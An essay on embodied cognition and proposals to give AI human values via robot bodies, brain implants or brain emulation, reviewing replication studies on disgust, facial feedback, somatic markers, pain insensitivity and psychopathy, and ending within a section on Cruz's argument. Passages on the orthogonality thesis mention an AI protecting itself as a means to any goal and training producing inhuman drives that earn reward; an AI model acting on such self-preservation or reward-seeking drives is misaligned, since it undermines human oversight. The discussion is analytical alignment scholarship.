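# Embodied cognition and proposals to give AI human values through bodies, brain implants or mind uploading

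## What embodied cognition claims and what transferring values would mean

Embodied cognition is a family of theories according to which the body's structure, states and actions shape thinking or are part of it. The theories developed from the 1980s onwards in philosophy, psychology and robotics, in opposition to computationalism, which then dominated cognitive science. Computationalism is the view that the brain is a kind of computer, in which the senses turn light and sound into symbols, the brain transforms the symbols according to rules, and the result is behaviour. On this view, the body supplies the input and carries out the output, but a theory of thinking can otherwise ignore it.

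Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the idea to explain how a machine could come to care about what people care about. If human values grow out of a body that gets hungry, hurts and eventually dies, a machine might get them from a body of its own. Engineers might instead connect the machine through brain implants to people who already have the values, or copy a human brain into software and hope that the values are copied too. All of these proposals rely on the claim that minds depend on bodies, but they need different versions of it.

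### How much the body matters to thinking

Lawrence Shapiro and Shannon Spaulding's *Embodied Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a research programme whose members agree on little except that cognitive science has underrated the body. The claim that cognition is embodied can therefore be close to a truism or quite radical, depending on who makes it.

The mildest claim of embodied cognition is that the body influences thinking. The psychologists Tucker and Ellis showed people objects such as a pan and asked whether each was upright. People answered by pressing a button with their left or right index finger, and they were quicker with the right finger when the handle pointed right, even though the question wasn't about the handle. This is probably because seeing a handle prepares the hand that would grasp it. Anatomy has larger effects of the same kind. Newen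 and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, compare human eyes with a horse's. Human eyes face forward and share a field of roughly 135 degrees, in which people judge depth well. Each of a horse's eyes covers 200 to 210 degrees, but the two fields overlap by only 65 to 80. The horse can see nearly all the way around itself, which suits a prey animal, but its depth perception is much poorer outside the overlap. A computationalist can accept all of this, since it changes only what goes into the program.

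A bolder claim is that the body's form supplies the concepts people think with. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the classic case in 1980. They argued that people understand unfamiliar things through familiar ones, as when a child who knows what a foot race is uses that knowledge to learn what an election is. Some concepts must come first, since not every concept can be learned through an earlier one. Lakoff and Johnson proposed concepts like up, front and push, which a child acquires by moving an upright body about. On this view, talk of prices going "up" makes sense to people indirectly because humans stand upright. Lakoff and Johnson supposed that a spherical creature would be unable to form some human concepts. Shapiro and Spaulding object that there is no such creature to test.

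Later researchers looked for evidence in the brain. When people hear "kick", "pick" or "lick", the areas that control the foot, the hand or the mouth become active, and some psychologists concluded that the movement is part of what the word means. Mahon and Caramazza propose instead that hearing "kick" makes a person think of moving a leg, which activates the motor areas, and that the word's meaning doesn't depend on this process. If they are right, the brain evidence supports only the mild claim that body and thought influence each other. The bolder claim, that movement is part of meaning, also looks weakest for the abstract concepts morality needs, such as "justice", because it is hard to name a movement that goes with them. The argument over abstract concepts is far from settled, and psychologists also doubt whether some of the field's most-cited findings replicate.

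The boldest claim is that the body is part of the thinking system. People explaining how to fold a fitted sheet usually mime the folding, and Newen and Gallagher cite research on gesture to argue that the hands help to form such a thought as well as express it. Even so, the hands might only aid the thinking without being part of it. Shapiro and Spaulding explain the difference with a scone. Baking powder and a hot oven both make a scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of the scone. Computationalists think the body is like the oven, in that it affects thinking but isn't part of it. On the strict reading that Newen and Gallagher spell out, a bodily feature is "constitutive" of a mental process only if the process could not occur without it in any possible world. Gallagher's own work uses a looser standard, which requires only tight two-way causal dependence between brain, body and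 surroundings.

Stronger versions of the embodied cognition thesis are not always more helpful to someone who hopes to give a machine human values. If the body merely influences thinking, giving a machine a body will probably make some difference to how it thinks, but we can't infer what difference. If the body's form supplies concepts, a robot with wheels and a ring of cameras should end up with concepts suited to wheels and cameras, which is a reason to build something very like a human body rather than assume any body will do. If the body is part of the thinking system, software that copies only a brain leaves out part of the mind.

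### The four Es

Since academic meetings in 2006 and 2007, researchers have grouped embodied cognition with the closely related ideas of embedded, extended and enactive cognition under the name "4E cognition". Newen and Gallagher illustrate the differences between the four with the example of a blind person who uses a white cane to find the way.

The person's skill with the cane is embodied in that it depends on the body, and they distinguish a weak reading of this from a strong one. On the weak reading, the skill depends on the brain's representation of the body, in which arm and cane become one limb with practice. On the strong reading, it depends on the arm itself, so if surgery shortened the arm, the person would have to learn to use the cane again. The difference matters for copying brains because a good copy would include the representation of the arm but not the arm itself.

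The skill is embedded because its surroundings causally support it, for example through the physical markings that many stations and streets now have at crossings. Martin and Schwartz found similar support in arithmetic, where children are better at working out a quarter of eight when they can handle pieces of pie than when they can only look at them.

Extended cognition goes further and counts the cane as part of the mind. Its best-known source is a 1998 essay by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of the Museum of Modern Art in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers it. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind, provided that he reliably has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without much thought. Clark later made a similar case for writing,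 because people often work out their thoughts on paper. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that this argument confuses being connected to a thinking process with being part of one, and they point out that the surface of a bowling alley affects a ball's spin without spinning itself.

Shapiro has raised a different difficulty. The argument from Otto's notebook works only if what a thing does matters and what it is made of does not. But then anything that did the same job as a body could replace it. People who want to upload minds can welcome that conclusion, but it is awkward for people who think that a machine needs something like flesh.

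Enactive cognition is the view that thinking and perceiving consist partly in skilled action. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Its proponents often cite a device that turns images from a head-mounted camera into patterns of touch on the skin or tongue. After only hours of practice, a person who had lost their sight could recognise the shapes of a table and the chairs around it, but the device worked only if the wearer controlled the camera's movements. One branch of enactivism treats cognition as a richer version of the processes by which a bacterium keeps itself alive.

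### Two meanings of having a body

The word "embodiment" needs a qualifier because a robot can be embodied in one sense and not in another. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built between 1966 and 1972, photographed its surroundings, constructed a symbolic model of them and computed a plan before it moved. Some tasks took it days. The roboticist Rodney Brooks left out the model in his robot Allen and wired its sensors directly to three competing mechanisms, Avoid, Wander and Explore. Allen could "use the world as its own model", as Brooks put it, and robot vacuum cleaners descend from this approach. Allen was embodied in one sense, but all three mechanisms concerned where it went, and none registered the robot's own condition.

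A machine may have a body in the sense of sensors and limbs, or in the sense of something that can be damaged and needs maintenance. Animals have bodies in both senses. They stay alive by keeping internal variables such as energy and temperature within a safe range, which is called homeostasis. They also sense the state of their own bodies, which is called interoception. Homeostasis and interoception work together in hunger, when an animal feels that its energy is low and the feeling drives it to eat.

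Newen and Gallagher use the humanoid robot Sophia, their example of a robot that relies on a language model, to show how much of emotion a robot can lack even with sensors and limbs. They start from a theory that describes emotions by seven kinds of feature. Faced with an aggressive dog, such a robot could detect the animal, judge it dangerous and say so, put on a frightened face, and back away or freeze. It would have no bodily arousal and no experience of fear. Because it would not feel the fear, the company of a trusted friend could not soothe it as it soothes people. They suggest that one might call the result a new type of emotion, without body or consciousness, instead of insisting that it either is or is not emotion. People who want to build vulnerable machines would say that caring begins with what this robot lacks.

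### Knowing what people value, and valuing it

An agent's values are the things it will act to bring about or protect for their own sake. They are distinct from its knowledge of what others value. For example, a con artist can know exactly what a victim loves without loving it too.

*The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the distinction to AI. A sufficiently intelligent machine will understand what people mean by their wishes, perhaps better than they do, but this understanding does not by itself give it a reason to grant those wishes. One commenter imagines a superhuman intelligence that can calculate what would be best for you according to your own values, your cat's or Genghis Khan's. All of these calculations could be accurate, so accuracy cannot determine which one the machine acts on. Another commenter describes a program that predicts the flight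 of a tennis ball perfectly but moves the racket out of its way because of one wrong instruction. The movement is a mistake only by the standard of what the programmer wanted.

Something similar can happen in people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, can still know moral principles but struggle with everyday moral decisions. Current language models mostly carry out what users intend rather than merely predict it, which makes the distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it less clear. This is evidence of how the models behave, but it does not settle whether they value anything for its own sake or would keep behaving well in circumstances unlike their training.

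Value transfer means getting human values into a machine as the machine's own motives, by whatever route. Alignment means that an AI system's aims and conduct agree with what people want or have reason to want. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide the alignment problem into the normative problem of which values AI systems should follow and the technical problem of how to ensure that they follow them. They also point out that writers on the subject often leave the meaning of "human values" to intuition. This vagueness matters for value transfer because a machine that took on all human motives would take on spite and partisanship as well as kindness, so a transfer could succeed completely and still produce a badly aligned machine.

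A machine might also be safe without having very human-like motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines the fear that current training methods will give AIs a mix of strange, inhuman drives that earn rewards in training but lead to catastrophe once the systems are more powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this concern in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay's author grants that it has force but worries less than they do, especially about AIs of intermediate capability. If that is right, giving machines human motives is less urgent, though this doesn't settle whether it could work.

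### The orthogonality thesis

The standard explanation for why a very intelligent machine might lack human values is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, so the term covers values in the sense above. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On this view, a brilliant agent could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

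Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they liked. He thinks a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

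David Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no amount of learning would force a machine to care. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs, say about right and wrong, can motivate by themselves, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an excellent planner could lack the ability to grasp them. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goals are physically possible as well as conceivable.

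Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not care about food, air, temperature, injury or its offspring, whereas it would be unsurprising if an intelligent alien did, because the alien would be a product of evolution. Supporters of embodiment can read this list as a guide to what a machine should be built to need. One of them, Cruz, rejects Bostrom's thesis outright and argues that any fully intelligent machine will share human moral foundations. Bostrom also points out that almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that still exists, so even a machine whose goal was to count grains of sand would protect itself. This makes self-protection hard to interpret, since a machine that avoids damage may be doing so only to achieve some other goal.

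### From human bodies to machine values

Proposals for transferring human values to AI follow three routes. The first is to give the machine a body, usually meaning something it must keep within safe limits, in the hope that concern for its own state will grow into concern for others. The second is to join it to human bodies through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read from or write to the nervous system, so that it picks up people's values from neural signals. The third is to copy a human brain. This would mean starting from a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, and working towards whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. Bostrom thinks that such a copy might inherit the motives of the person it came from, but he warns that those motives could easily become corrupted during the copying,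 or later, while the software runs or when someone enhances it.

The argument for giving machines bodies often moves very quickly from the human case to the artificial one, and on the way it can run together three different claims:

- Bodies shape the values that humans have.
- Nothing could have human values without a body. (A body is necessary.)
- Anything with a suitably vulnerable body would have human values. (A body is sufficient.)

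Evidence about people bears mainly on the claim that bodies shape human values. It does not establish that a body is necessary, because the same values might arise in another way. Even if a body were necessary, it might not be sufficient. An engineer who hopes to give a robot human values by giving it a body needs the sufficiency claim, or something close to it, and that claim looks false as it stands. Wasps and sharks have bodies that need food and can suffer injury, and neither has human values. Psychopaths have human bodies and feel little compunction about behaving immorally. A defender can answer that psychopaths lack the physiological responses that usually accompany moral decisions, so something in their bodies is missing. That may be right, but a defender who says so gives up the claim that a vulnerable body is enough and relies instead on a particular set of responses.

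In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky repeats his analogy for what goes wrong. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the instructions for growing it are in the animal, so another species put out in the cold won't necessarily grow a coat. Growing fur in response to cold takes more built-in machinery than growing it regardless, because the animal also needs a sensor and a link between the sensor and fur growth. Hunger, pain and the company of other people may affect a child in much the same way, because they act on a nervous system that evolved to respond to them with attachment, shame or sympathy. In a machine without that preparation, their effects will depend on its design.

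A body could still be one of several ingredients that together are enough to give an AI human values, and the objection does not apply to a proposal that names the other ingredients and explains how to build them. The analogy also has less force against copying a brain, because a faithful copy would include whatever part of the machinery is in the brain. With implants, the machinery stays in the human, and the difficulty is whether anything would transfer to the machine and become its own motive.

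Proposals differ in what they would transfer, what they would leave out, and what evidence supports them. They may transfer motives, information about people's preferences, a signal to train on, or the wiring of a nervous system. As for what is left out, a copied brain may lack its body, and a robot with a battery to protect has had no childhood. The evidence may be a working system, a simulation, an analogy with people, or only an argument.

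The last question is whether the resulting agent would care about people or only about itself. Unlike Allen, a machine that keeps its own energy and temperature within range has a stake in its own condition. But a person nearby may matter to it only as a helper, an obstacle or a source of spare parts.

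## Experiments and patients: how far the body shapes human moral judgement

Psychologists have mostly tested whether the body shapes moral judgement by disgusting people and then asking them about right and wrong. Disgust suits these experiments because a bad smell or rotten food can cause it without anyone having done wrong. Anger usually comes with the thought that someone has behaved badly, so an experimenter who made people angry could not tell whether the feeling or the thought had made their judgements harsher. If people condemn a shoplifter more severely when the room stinks, a bodily feeling unrelated to the theft has changed their moral judgement.

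### Judging while disgusted

Simone Schnall and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). Participants rated how wrong various acts were with fart spray in the air, at a filthy desk, after recalling a disgusting experience, or after watching a film scene in which a drug addict digs through a public toilet. The researchers reported that disgust could make judgements harsher in all four experiments. With the desk, the memory and the film, this happened only in people who habitually notice their own bodily sensations, which is consistent with gut feelings influencing the judgements.

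The effects look weaker when averaged over all participants. Psychologists often report the gap between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) gives a d of 0.75 for the smell (120 participants), but only 0.27 for the film (133), 0.13 for the desk (43) and 0.04 for the memory (69).

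Landy and Goodwin pooled these results with those of other researchers, for a total of 50 experiments and roughly 5,000 participants. The combined effect size (d) was 0.11, which means that disgust accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in how harshly people judged. Even that figure is probably too high, because the published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, as one would expect if journals preferred positive results. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard statistical method to estimate the results missing from the published record, and added ten such studies, the effect fell to −0.01.

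They also doubt that the experiments isolated disgust. Someone seated at a greasy desk may well be annoyed with the researcher, and that annoyance could make them judge the shoplifter more harshly. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water were the harshest, which suggests that discomfort alone can harden judgements at least as much as disgust. In a second experiment, however, imitation vomit led people to punish offences against purity, such as sexual taboos, more harshly than other offences, while ice water had the opposite effect. Landy and Goodwin had found no difference between the two kinds of offence.

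Taste and smell looked like an exception. The experiments that used them had an average d of 0.37, and one proposed explanation was that disgust began as a reflex for spitting out poison. The most striking result came from Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz, who in 2011 gave 57 people either a bitter herbal drink, a sweet one or water. The bitter drink made moral judgements much harsher, with a d of 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with the sweet drink.

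In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues reported eleven repetitions of that experiment, with 1,137 people in the United States and Europe, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants drank a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water in one go and judged six stories, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and one about a politician who condemns corruption while taking bribes. They rated the bitter drink nearly 6 out of 7 for disgustingness. But on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 100, the average judgement was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In the pooled analysis, judgements after the bitter drink did not differ detectably from those after water or the sweet drink.

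About 58% of the participants whose guesses Ghelfi and colleagues could check had no idea what the experiment was about. In this group, judgements were harsher after the bitter drink (72.4) and the sweet drink (72.2) than after water (67.9). Schnall had predicted something like the bitter drink's result, on the grounds that people discount a feeling once they know where it came from. But because the sweet drink had almost the same result, any effect the drinks had seems to have come from drinking something with a flavour, and to have had little to do with disgust.

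Schnall's other explanation, that only people who attend closely to their bodies show the effect, has not held up either. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues tested it with 1,412 people in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* and found no effect of disgust, whether or not people were sensitive to their bodily states. The boldest hypothesis in this field is that disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong. Landy and Goodwin found a small effect in 13 studies (d = 0.21), but the two experiments in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, with 87 and 510 participants, found none.

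The effects of feeling clean have replicated no better than those of feeling dirty. Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged less severely after thinking about cleanliness or washing their hands. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* repeated both experiments. The first replication, with 208 people, found a d of −0.01, compared with −0.60 in the original, and the second, with 126 people, found 0.01, compared with −0.85. In *Clean Data*, Schnall objected that so many participants in the replications chose the most severe ratings that a difference could not appear. This is a fair objection to those two experiments, but it is weaker against the bitter-drink replication, where average ratings were near 70 out of 100.

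Experiments on behaviour come closer to measuring people's values than ratings of stories do. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) tested an earlier report that disgust makes people behave less ethically. Its three replications, with 1,239 participants, found no effect on behaviour.

There is much stronger evidence that easily disgusted people tend to be stern moral judges than there is for the effects of inducing disgust in the laboratory. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 72,443 people and found a modest correlation of 0.23. This does not show that being easily disgusted makes people stern. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may be disgusted more often because they are more likely to notice things like unwashed bodies and dog mess, which usually result from someone breaking a rule. Political conservatism could also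 make people both more easily disgusted and more punitive.

Hawkins, Ypsilanti and Examilioti (2025), in *Determining neurophysiological responses to physical and moral disgust elicitors*, reviewed 44 studies that measured responses such as facial muscle activity, heart rate, sweating and brain activity. They concluded that revulsion at filth and revulsion at violations of bodily purity are closely related, but that other moral violations may produce responses more like anger or fear. So people who say that fraud disgusts them may be using the word loosely. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a finding by Vicario and colleagues that hungrier people condemn wrongdoing less. Hunger also reduces physical disgust, so moral condemnation and physical disgust may share some mechanisms. If it holds, the finding would help the case for embodiment, because it involves interoception and a real bodily need.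 Given what happened with the bitter drink finding, I would want a large replication before relying on it.

### Pens, smiles and sentences

Research on disgust developed alongside broader work on how posture and movement affect thought. One hypothesis, which goes back to Darwin, is that facial expressions influence the emotions they express. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper tested this by asking people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding the pen between the teeth pulls the face into something like a smile, whereas holding it between the lips prevents one. Strack (2017), in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science*, explains that the pen was meant to keep people from realising they were smiling and concluding that they must be amused, so that any effect would have to come more directly from the face.

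In the original study, people who held a pen between their teeth rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale than people who held it between their lips. Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues (2016) then coordinated 17 replications that followed one agreed protocol. Their *Registered Replication Report* found a pooled difference of 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.16. *Kinds of Replication* describes the 1,894 participants as moderately amused however they held the pen. Strack disputed the report's conclusion. To reconcile the two results, *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* proposes that the effect depends on the presence of other people.

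Supporters and critics of the hypothesis then designed a study together, the Many Smiles Collaboration, so that neither side could blame the method afterwards. It had 3,878 participants in 19 countries. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Lab Test of the Facial Feedback Hypothesis*, report that people felt happier when they copied a smiling face or deliberately moved the muscles used in smiling. These tasks could strengthen existing happiness or produce it. The evidence for the pen task was less conclusive.

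Facial feedback probably exists, but the surviving evidence comes mainly from tasks in which people could tell they were smiling. It therefore doesn't settle the question the pen-in-mouth experiment was meant to answer, which is whether the muscles affect feeling directly or through how people interpret their own expression. Only a direct effect would give much support to the idea that the body does some of the evaluating.

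The action-sentence compatibility effect was the equivalent finding for language. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak had people indicate whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards themselves for a sentence about someone giving them a pen. Textbooks and reviews used the result as evidence that people understand sentences partly by simulating the actions in them. In a replication published by Richard Morey and colleagues in 2022, none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was practically zero.

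This result removes one of the main reasons for believing that movement contributes to meaning. It doesn't refute every theory of this kind, because the laboratories tested one version of the task. But if the direction of a hand movement makes no measurable difference to understanding a sentence about handing over a pen, it would be surprising if movement played a large part in understanding "justice".

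### The somatic marker hypothesis

A whiff of something foul is a weak intervention, and it lasts for minutes. Brain damage can change how a person responds to the body for life, and the most influential theory of how bodily feeling guides decisions came from patients. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, who would later propose building machines with vulnerable bodies, treated people whose intelligence survived damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but whose lives fell apart. They lost jobs, money and marriages through decisions that they could see were bad. Damasio proposed that they lacked "somatic markers", bodily feelings that steer people towards or away from an option. The hypothesis runs as follows:

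1. Something turns out well or badly, and the body reacts. The heart speeds up, say, or the stomach tightens.
2. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex comes to link that kind of situation with that bodily state.
3. When a similar option comes up, this region sets off the bodily state again and other parts of the brain sense it. Damasio calls this the body loop. The brain can also take a short cut, the "as-if body loop", in which it activates its own representation of the state while the body stays as it was.
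4. The feeling marks the option as attractive or dangerous, sometimes without the person's being aware of it, and so narrows the choice before any careful reasoning begins.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw from four decks, two that pay $100 a card and two that pay $50, but the $100 decks also carry heavy penalties. Over ten cards, a player loses a net $250 from a $100 deck and gains a net $250 from a $50 deck. Healthy people gradually come to favour the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing the $100 decks.

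In 1997 the team measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and they started to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This is close to the difference between knowing and caring that matters so much for AI, which is one reason the experiment has been discussed for so long outside neurology.

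Two later studies cast doubt on this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail as the game went on and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so the sweating may reflect what they already knew. The bad decks also begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to prefer them and must then unlearn that preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the decks in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. Their difficulty in the original game may have been with unlearning a preference, a much narrower problem than a lack of bodily guidance.

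The evidence that is hardest for embodied cognition to explain comes from people with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and blood pressure degenerate. Their bodies can no longer produce most of the reactions that Damasio's theory describes, yet Heims and colleagues found in 2004 that they played the gambling task normally. Damasio can reply that their brains use the as-if loop. That may be correct, but then the hypothesis shows only that decisions depend on the body in a weak sense, as in the weak reading of the blind person's skill with the cane, because the brain can go on using its own representation of bodily states after the body stops supplying them. These patients fell ill as adults, so their brains may still have needed a body to learn what those states were like.

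### Moral judgement after brain damage

In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Damasio and other colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, twelve people with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a parent must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. The patients with ventromedial damage were much more willing than the other groups to approve of harming one person to save several.

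The difference appeared only in dilemmas of this sort, where a repellent act done by one's own hand would save more lives. The patients judged as others did when the harm was less personal, and like everyone else they rejected personal harm that served a selfish end, such as getting rid of an unwanted newborn. People with ventromedial damage therefore keep most of their moral judgements but seem to lose a strong aversion that normally competes with counting lives. In another 2007 study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that such patients were more likely than healthy people to turn down an unfair share of money, even though refusing left them with nothing, so the damage does not make them coldly calculating.

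These patients have ordinary bodies, but they have damage to a part of the brain that connects situations with emotional responses. Their responses to the dilemmas therefore show that emotion contributes to some moral judgements, which is a weaker conclusion than saying that the body contributes to them. The patients also grew up with intact brains and presumably learned most of their values before the injury.

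The age at which the damage occurs seems to matter. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, yet they lied and stole, showed little guilt, and did not respond to punishment. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems when tested. The study covered only two patients, and early damage can disrupt more than emotion, but the contrast fits the idea that people need working emotional responses to acquire values in childhood and need them less to keep those values afterwards.

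### People who have never felt pain

If concern for others depends on a bodily experience, that experience is most obviously pain, since someone who had never been hurt might not see why hurting people is bad. The few people born unable to feel pain offer something close to a test of this idea, because they have lacked the experience throughout their development.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve patients born unable to feel pain. The patients judged the pain of injuries described in words much as other people did, and they were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower, varied more from one another, and found the clips less upsetting. Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional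 empathy gave higher pain ratings.

People who have never felt pain seem to lack a quick and reliable way of noticing when something hurts, but can partly make up for this if they are already inclined to feel for others. That inclination would have to come from something other than experience of pain. A defender of embodiment can point out that the patients still knew hunger, fatigue, fear, grief and being comforted, so they had plenty of bodily feeling from which to build an understanding of suffering. Their bodies were also as vulnerable as anyone's, and often more damaged because they did not notice injuries. The study is therefore evidence against the need for pain in particular, but no study of humans could provide evidence about a creature with no bodily feelings at all.

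### Psychopathy and the missing response to distress

Psychopaths are a counterexample to the claim that a vulnerable body is enough to produce moral concern. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and researchers usually assess it with a checklist of traits such as callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse and impulsive behaviour. People who score highly can still learn moral rules. In "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care" (2010), Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much like other people. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathic traits and abnormal moral judgement.

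There is also evidence for the reply that psychopaths lack some of the usual bodily responses. In a 1997 study, James Blair and colleagues measured sweating in 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners as they looked at pictures. The psychopaths responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or rejecting another. The offenders showed less activity than the other men in regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. So the offenders may be able to share another person's feelings without often doing so.

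Psychopathy counts against the hope that concern for others will grow out of concern for oneself. Psychopaths have a stake in their own survival, bodily feelings, a human upbringing, and possibly even the ability to simulate what others feel. But many of them lack a disposition to be moved by other people's distress without being prompted. An engineer who gave a robot a body that could be damaged would have given it a stake in its own survival, but would still have to supply that disposition.

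### How much of the thesis holds for values

I think the human evidence on values supports only the mildest version of embodied cognition, which holds that the body influences thinking. Even that influence looks small when researchers manipulate it from moment to moment. If bodily feedback were part of moral judgement in the strict sense, people who lose much of that feedback, or never had an important part of it, should judge very differently. Researchers have not thoroughly tested moral judgement in patients with pure autonomic failure, but these patients decide normally in the game that was supposed to show that decisions need bodily signals. People who have never felt pain can still care about it in others.

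The evidence that emotion shapes moral judgement is stronger. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes some moral judgements, and people who respond weakly to others' distress tend to behave more callously. Supporters of embodiment often count these findings as evidence for their view because emotions normally involve the body, but the findings are equally compatible with the view that values depend on brain circuits that evolved in creatures with bodies and can now run, at least for a while, with little input from the body.

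None of these experiments can test whether a body is necessary for values to form. Their subjects are adults who had decades of being fed, hurt, held and scolded before they smelled something foul or held a pen in the mouth, so we can learn little from a null result about what those decades contributed. The closest evidence comes from the two patients with early brain damage, whose cases suggest that emotional responses matter a great deal during childhood, and from people born without pain, whose cases suggest that no single bodily feeling is indispensable. A developmental version of the thesis could therefore still be true. An engineer would then have to provide much more than a battery and some damage sensors, because the machine's upbringing, and its readiness to respond to the people raising it, would be as important as its body.

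## Cruz's argument that any fully intelligent machine will share human moral foundations

One argument from bodies to values would survive even if every laboratory finding about disgust and smiling were wrong. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a machine as intelligent as a person would need a body, and that living in the world with a body would give it the moral foundations that people have. Joe Cruz, a philosopher at Williams College, knew about the failed pen experiment and thought it had been a mistake to rest embodied cognition on studies of that kind. His own argument is more abstract:

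1. An AI with intelligence as general and adaptable as a human being's will have to be embodied.
2. An embodied agent has to live with finite resources, needs other agents' cooperation in order to flourish, and depends on a shared culture of tools, buildings and knowledge.
3. These conditions are what give rise to human morality.
4. So a fully intelligent AI will share the foundations of human morality, and AIs will differ in their values no more than people do.

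Cruz mainly treats the body as something with sensors and limbs, placed among people and things, and says little about whether anything could damage it.

Cruz supports the first premise with research on leeches. The nerve cells that drive a leech's swimming fire too slowly to produce useful movement unless they get normal feedback from the water. Examples like this show how evolved creatures act intelligently. Cruz grants that other ways of acting intelligently are not impossible, so "will have to be embodied" seems a little strong.

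Cruz derives morality from the conditions in the second premise. He argues that values are useful only because there isn't enough of everything, so agents have to rank their desires. Scarcity also makes agents' plans conflict, so each has to consider what the others want, and Cruz thinks this raises questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. An agent that needs partners must also treat them as more than objects or obstacles, and nobody can take part in a culture without some understanding of how its members think people should behave.

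Cruz expects AIs to be moral only in the way that people are, which includes doing wrong fairly often. He suspects that a machine with no selfishness would seem "off" to people, and not quite intelligent.

### Dogs, sand-counters and virtual bodies

Cruz's main example of open-ended intelligence is the dog. He ranks dogs second only to humans, although bonobos, dolphins, elephants and African grey parrots all have serious cognitive advantages over them. Dogs respond to human emotions, are comfortable in houses and streets, and look to people for guidance. An AI would have to fit into human life in a similar way before people would call it intelligent, and Cruz thinks fitting in would require it to take part in human morality.

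The dog example is better evidence against Cruz's argument than for it. Wolves have much the same bodies as dogs, live with scarce food, and hunt and raise their young in packs, yet they don't fit into human households. Dogs do because people spent thousands of years keeping and breeding the animals that got on with them. Cruz himself mentions this "massive artificial selective pressure". That selection resembles training an AI more than giving one a body.

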